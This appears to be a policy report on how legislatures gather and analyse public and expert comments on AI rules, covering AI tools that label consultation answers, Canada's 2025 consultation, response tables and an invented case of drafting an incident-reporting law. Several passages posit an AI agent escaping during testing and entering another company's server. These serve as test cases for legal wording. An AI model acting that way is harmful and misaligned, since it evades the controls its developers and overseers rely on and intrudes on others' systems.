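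Some evidence, such as the details of an unrepaired security flaw, has to be heard in private. The host can still publish, within a week, who attended, the questions, a summary of the arguments and every request to change the text. Companies should be able to correct factual errors in the summary but not remove their own requests. The EU's drafters, by contrast, published no minutes of their workshops with AI companies. Publishing requests may make companies less candid, but a company that wants a law changed should be prepared to say so publicly.

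### Reading comments with AI

A large docket can take months to read, so governments increasingly use language models. Most of these tools propose a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and the software then labels each answer with the themes it contains.

Evaluators usually compare these labels with people's using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It falls when the tool misses a theme and when it adds a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in an answer and the tool finds only A and B. All of the tool's labels are right (a precision of 1), but it has found two thirds of the themes (a recall of ⅔). The score is

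F1 = 2 × 1 × ⅔ ÷ (1 + ⅔) = 0.8.

Three British evaluations report such scores. Two, both titled *Consult Evaluation*, cover a government tool called Consult. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the Incubator for AI (2025) tested it on a consultation about disability benefits. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a different tool.

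| Test | Did reviewers start from the tool's labels? | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Transport tool, blind test | No | 0.75 |
| Transport tool, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

The two transport scores come from different questions, but the gap between them suggests that people who start from a tool's answer tend to accept it. The benefits evaluation found that Consult's labels matched a reviewer's more closely than two reviewers' labels matched each other (0.82 against 0.71). This comparison favours the tool because both reviewers started from its labels. If each reviewer makes a different correction, their labels differ more from each other's than from the tool's.

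These averages are also a poor guide to how the tool handles rare points. In the Scottish test, the label "Other" was for relevant points outside the listed themes. Consult used it 47 times and reviewers used it 793 times. Reviewers sometimes used it by mistake or to record a negative tone, but they also found new themes that the tool had not flagged. They later said that most of these themes had been on the tool's original long list, so they had been lost when the list was shortened. In the transport department's blind test, the tool found about 75% of the themes that people had found.

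The benefits evaluation excluded themes found in fewer than 5% of answers from its test of rankings, on the grounds that they would hardly affect the overall interpretation. Reviewers found that 4.5% of answers fitted no listed theme, which reassured the Incubator for AI that the tool had missed nothing common. That is reasonable, but 4.5% of the 70,738 answers is about 3,200, and a single one could identify a flaw in a safety test. Points about legal detail are usually rare. In *DOCKET*, provisions that received any comments received a median of two.

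Summaries may lose unusual views even without a cutoff. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarized opinions from the American public. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question about tariffs, scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought their view differed from most Americans'. On a question about AI, the gap was about 0.02. These gaps are small, the judging model agreed only moderately with people, and the opinions were not technical comments. The study supports checking summaries for lost minority views, but it does not show how often a summary would omit an engineer's point.

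The models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But a better model won't help if officials tell it to rank points by how many people made them.

#### Quotations that lead back to the source

Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a tool that attaches a word-for-word quotation to every topic it finds. They ran it on 4,322 responses to an EU consultation on consumer law and got 15,368 topic labels with 20,951 quotations, 99.1% of which matched the source. The match rate doesn't measure whether the topics are right or whether the tool found every point. Bertaglia and colleagues leave a systematic evaluation of the topics for later.

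Their account of what goes wrong is especially useful for technical advice. Before the language model sees a paragraph from an attached document, a formula scores it:

score = 0.55 × length + 0.45 × share of letters − 0.35 × digit penalty.

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and the model normally skips paragraphs that score below 0.50. If a short line such as "report within 72 hours" got 0.2 for length, 0.7 for letters and 0.2 for digits, its score would be 0.11 + 0.315 − 0.07 = 0.355. The tool would drop it unless it was needed to meet the minimum number of paragraphs kept per document. Bertaglia and colleagues say the formula works badly on tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements. They also removed appended academic papers and documents consisting only of annexes, which often contain technical evidence. The tool records skipped paragraphs, so a reviewer can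 check them for anything it missed.

Unreadable files cause similar losses. The *DOCKET* software could use about 71% of the comments it collected, but only 43% of those sent to the standards agency NIST.

The database that IFP built from comments on the White House's AI Action Plan is a good way to find proposals because users can search individual recommendations rather than themes. Many recommendations are tagged with the agency that would carry them out. However, IFP published no error rate when it launched the database, and its written summary sometimes merges requests that differ in law. For example, the summary groups together proposals for "requiring/allowing" laboratories to disclose security breaches, although merely allowing disclosure creates no duty and may change nothing.

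#### Canada's 2025 consultation

Canada used AI to sort comments on its next AI strategy and to help summarize them. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), ISED's official summary, reports that more than 11,300 participants gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The department classified the answers with models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had people check the work at several stages, and took parts of the summary directly from the models' output. It processed 32 reports by the 28 members of its task force the same way.

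ISED reports a success rate of "at least" 90% in sorting answers into categories. If that rate applied to every answer, up to 6,460 could be in the wrong category. BetaKit found that the department had not published its prompts or explained how it measured success. The four companies whose models did the sorting have an interest in Canadian AI policy, and Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the task force. Nothing suggests that this biased the sorting, and using several companies' models gives some protection, but a government should declare its choice of model as it would any other interest.

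In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the official summary with the experts' reports and concluded that the summary played down their disagreements. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and burden Canadian firms. The summary presented trust and safety as a goal that everyone shared. Geist relied on AI summaries of his own, so his comparison can't settle which account is more accurate. But anyone can check, because the department published the reports and the public's answers. Scassa points out that publishing them made the criticism possible.

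The summary's treatment of security supports Geist's broader complaint. It lists "incident reporting frameworks" alongside encryption and rules on where to store data, but does not give a deadline, define an incident or state how many experts asked for such frameworks. The department used the task force reports to refine its search for minority opinions, but the summary does not identify any it found this way. A legislator could learn from the summary that experts favoured incident reporting, but not what to put in a bill.

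Reading every answer may be more feasible than governments assume. Reviewers in the Scottish test took a median of 23 seconds to check the tool's labels on one answer. At that speed, checking all 64,600 Canadian answers would take about 413 hours. Long technical answers take much longer, but even if the total tripled, ten people could finish in under four weeks.

Someone also has to be responsible for the summary. Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024), in *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, interviewed 20 politicians and civil servants in Chile and Uruguay about such tools. Neither group could say clearly who should deal with the harm from careless use. A government should name an official who signs off the summary and publishes the prompts, the error rate and the list of points that fitted no theme.

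Officials should collect real comments rather than ask a model to predict them. When *DOCKET* had models comment on 558 sets of proposed rules, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a point made by a real commenter. About 6% of the models' claims concerned safety, compared with three quarters of the unions' claims in the same test.

### Answering each request

In a response table, officials number every distinct request and list who made it, which clause it concerns, what they decided and why. They quote the new wording for any request they accept, and for any they refuse they give a reason that the person who asked could dispute. Australia's consultation, with its 2024 interim response, came closest to this among those that Aaronson and Moreno compared.

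The table should not allow "noted" as a decision, because an agency that merely acknowledges a comment has usually rejected it without giving a reason. *DOCKET* found that when US agencies said they agreed with a comment, its wording entered the rule 74% of the time, and when they partly agreed, 53%. When they merely acknowledged a comment, the figure was 2.5%, about the same as when they disagreed (2.6%).

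Writing the table takes work, though grouping identical requests reduces it. Officials may also copy the same vague reason into hundreds of rows. That is harder to prevent, but journalists and opposition legislators can see the vague reasons and ask about them.

### How "test before release" becomes "consider testing"

A safety proposal can lose its force through a series of edits that each look harmless. This invented example follows one request into a bill.

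| Stage | Wording | What the edit removed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's request | A developer must test each new frontier model for the ability to break into computer systems before release, and send the results to the regulator | |
| Panel's report | Developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release | The duty, the specific ability and the regulator |
| Summary for legislators | Experts stressed the importance of testing | Who tests, what they test and when |
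| Draft bill | Developers shall consider appropriate testing | Any need to run a test |

The panel wanted a sentence that all its members could sign, the summary had to be short, and the drafter wanted flexibility as the science changed. Perhaps nobody meant to drop the duty to test, but a developer could comply with the final version by holding a meeting and deciding not to test. The US senators' roadmap had a similar result because it left compulsory testing before release for committees to study.

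A technical reviewer should compare the bill with the original request, not with the summary. For each clause, the reviewer should check who must act, what they must do, by when and to what standard, who sees the result, and what happens if they don't comply. A lawyer should work with the reviewer, because an ordinary word may have a special legal meaning and a duty that seems missing may be in another clause.

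The reviewer should then apply the text to real events. Applying California's SB 53 to a case where an agent escapes during testing would have revealed, before the vote, the gap that the July 2026 incidents exposed. This test depends on someone thinking of the right event, but it takes only a few days.

The reviewer should be someone who has tested models and did not write the proposal. Legislators can still weaken a clause, and the reviewer's public note only ensures that they know when they are doing so.

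### An invented case: six months to write a reporting duty

Suppose a legislature has 26 weeks to write a law that makes AI developers report serious incidents. It seeks different input through each of three channels.

| Channel | Participants | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Nine specialists: three who test models, two who investigate accidents in other industries, a regulator, a lawyer, an engineer from a small developer and a representative of people harmed by AI | Which events should trigger a report? What must it contain, and how soon can a developer know it? |
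| Docket | Anyone. In this example, 1,200 people and organisations | Which incidents would the draft miss? What would it cost? What else should the legislature have asked? |
| Assembly | 36 residents chosen by lot and paid for two weekends | Should developers report near misses that hurt nobody? How much should the public learn, and when? |

The assembly hears from an accident investigator, a developer, a person harmed by an AI system and a critic who thinks the duty is excessive. A vote of 20 to 16 among its 36 members is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, because the margin of error for a random sample of that size is about 16 percentage points. Legislators should pay more attention to the members' reasons than to the vote count.

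| Weeks | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The legislature publishes the problem, the panel members' declarations and a log of contacts with lobbyists |
| 3–7 | The panel invites short written accounts of past incidents and holds one confidential session with six developers, with a published summary |
| 8–9 | The panel publishes its options and a draft |
| 10–15 | The docket opens for six weeks. The assembly meets in weeks 11 and 13 |
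| 16–19 | Staff read the comments, then publish a response table and a second draft |
| 20–21 | Anyone may comment on the changes |
| 22–23 | Two technical reviewers and a lawyer test the text |
| 24–26 | Legislators debate and vote, and the reviewers check late amendments first |

Three of the 1,200 commenters notice that the draft covers only released models, so a developer would not have to report an agent that escaped during testing. If staff built their list of themes from a random sample of 150 comments, there is about a 67% chance (0.875³) that the sample would miss all three. The British transport department's guidance recommends samples of 100 to 200, so reading by hand can also miss rare points. A tool that ignored themes raised by fewer than 5% of commenters would drop the point unless at least 60 people made it. In this consultation, staff use software to group the requests but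 check all 3,600 answers themselves, and a panel member reads every request made by fewer than five people.

The response table then includes these rows:

| No. | Request | Decision | Change or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Cover escapes during testing | Accepted | Clause 4 now applies to "any model, released or not" |
| 42 | Cut the deadline from 72 hours to 24 | Partly accepted | 24 hours if the danger continues. Otherwise 72, because developers rarely know the cause on the first day |
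| 43 | Publish every report in full | Refused | Details could help attackers. The regulator will publish a summary within 90 days |

In week 21 a drafter limits clause 4 to incidents "resulting in serious harm" to match another law. Request 41 is still listed as accepted, but the reviewers test the new wording on an agent that leaves its test environment and enters another company's server without damaging anything. They find that the developer would not have to report it. The assembly had wanted near misses reported, so the legislators must either restore the earlier wording or explain to both groups why they refused.

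If the legislature loses a month, it should give up the citizens' assembly rather than the final review. Residents can advise later on what the regulator publishes, but late amendments need to be checked before the vote.
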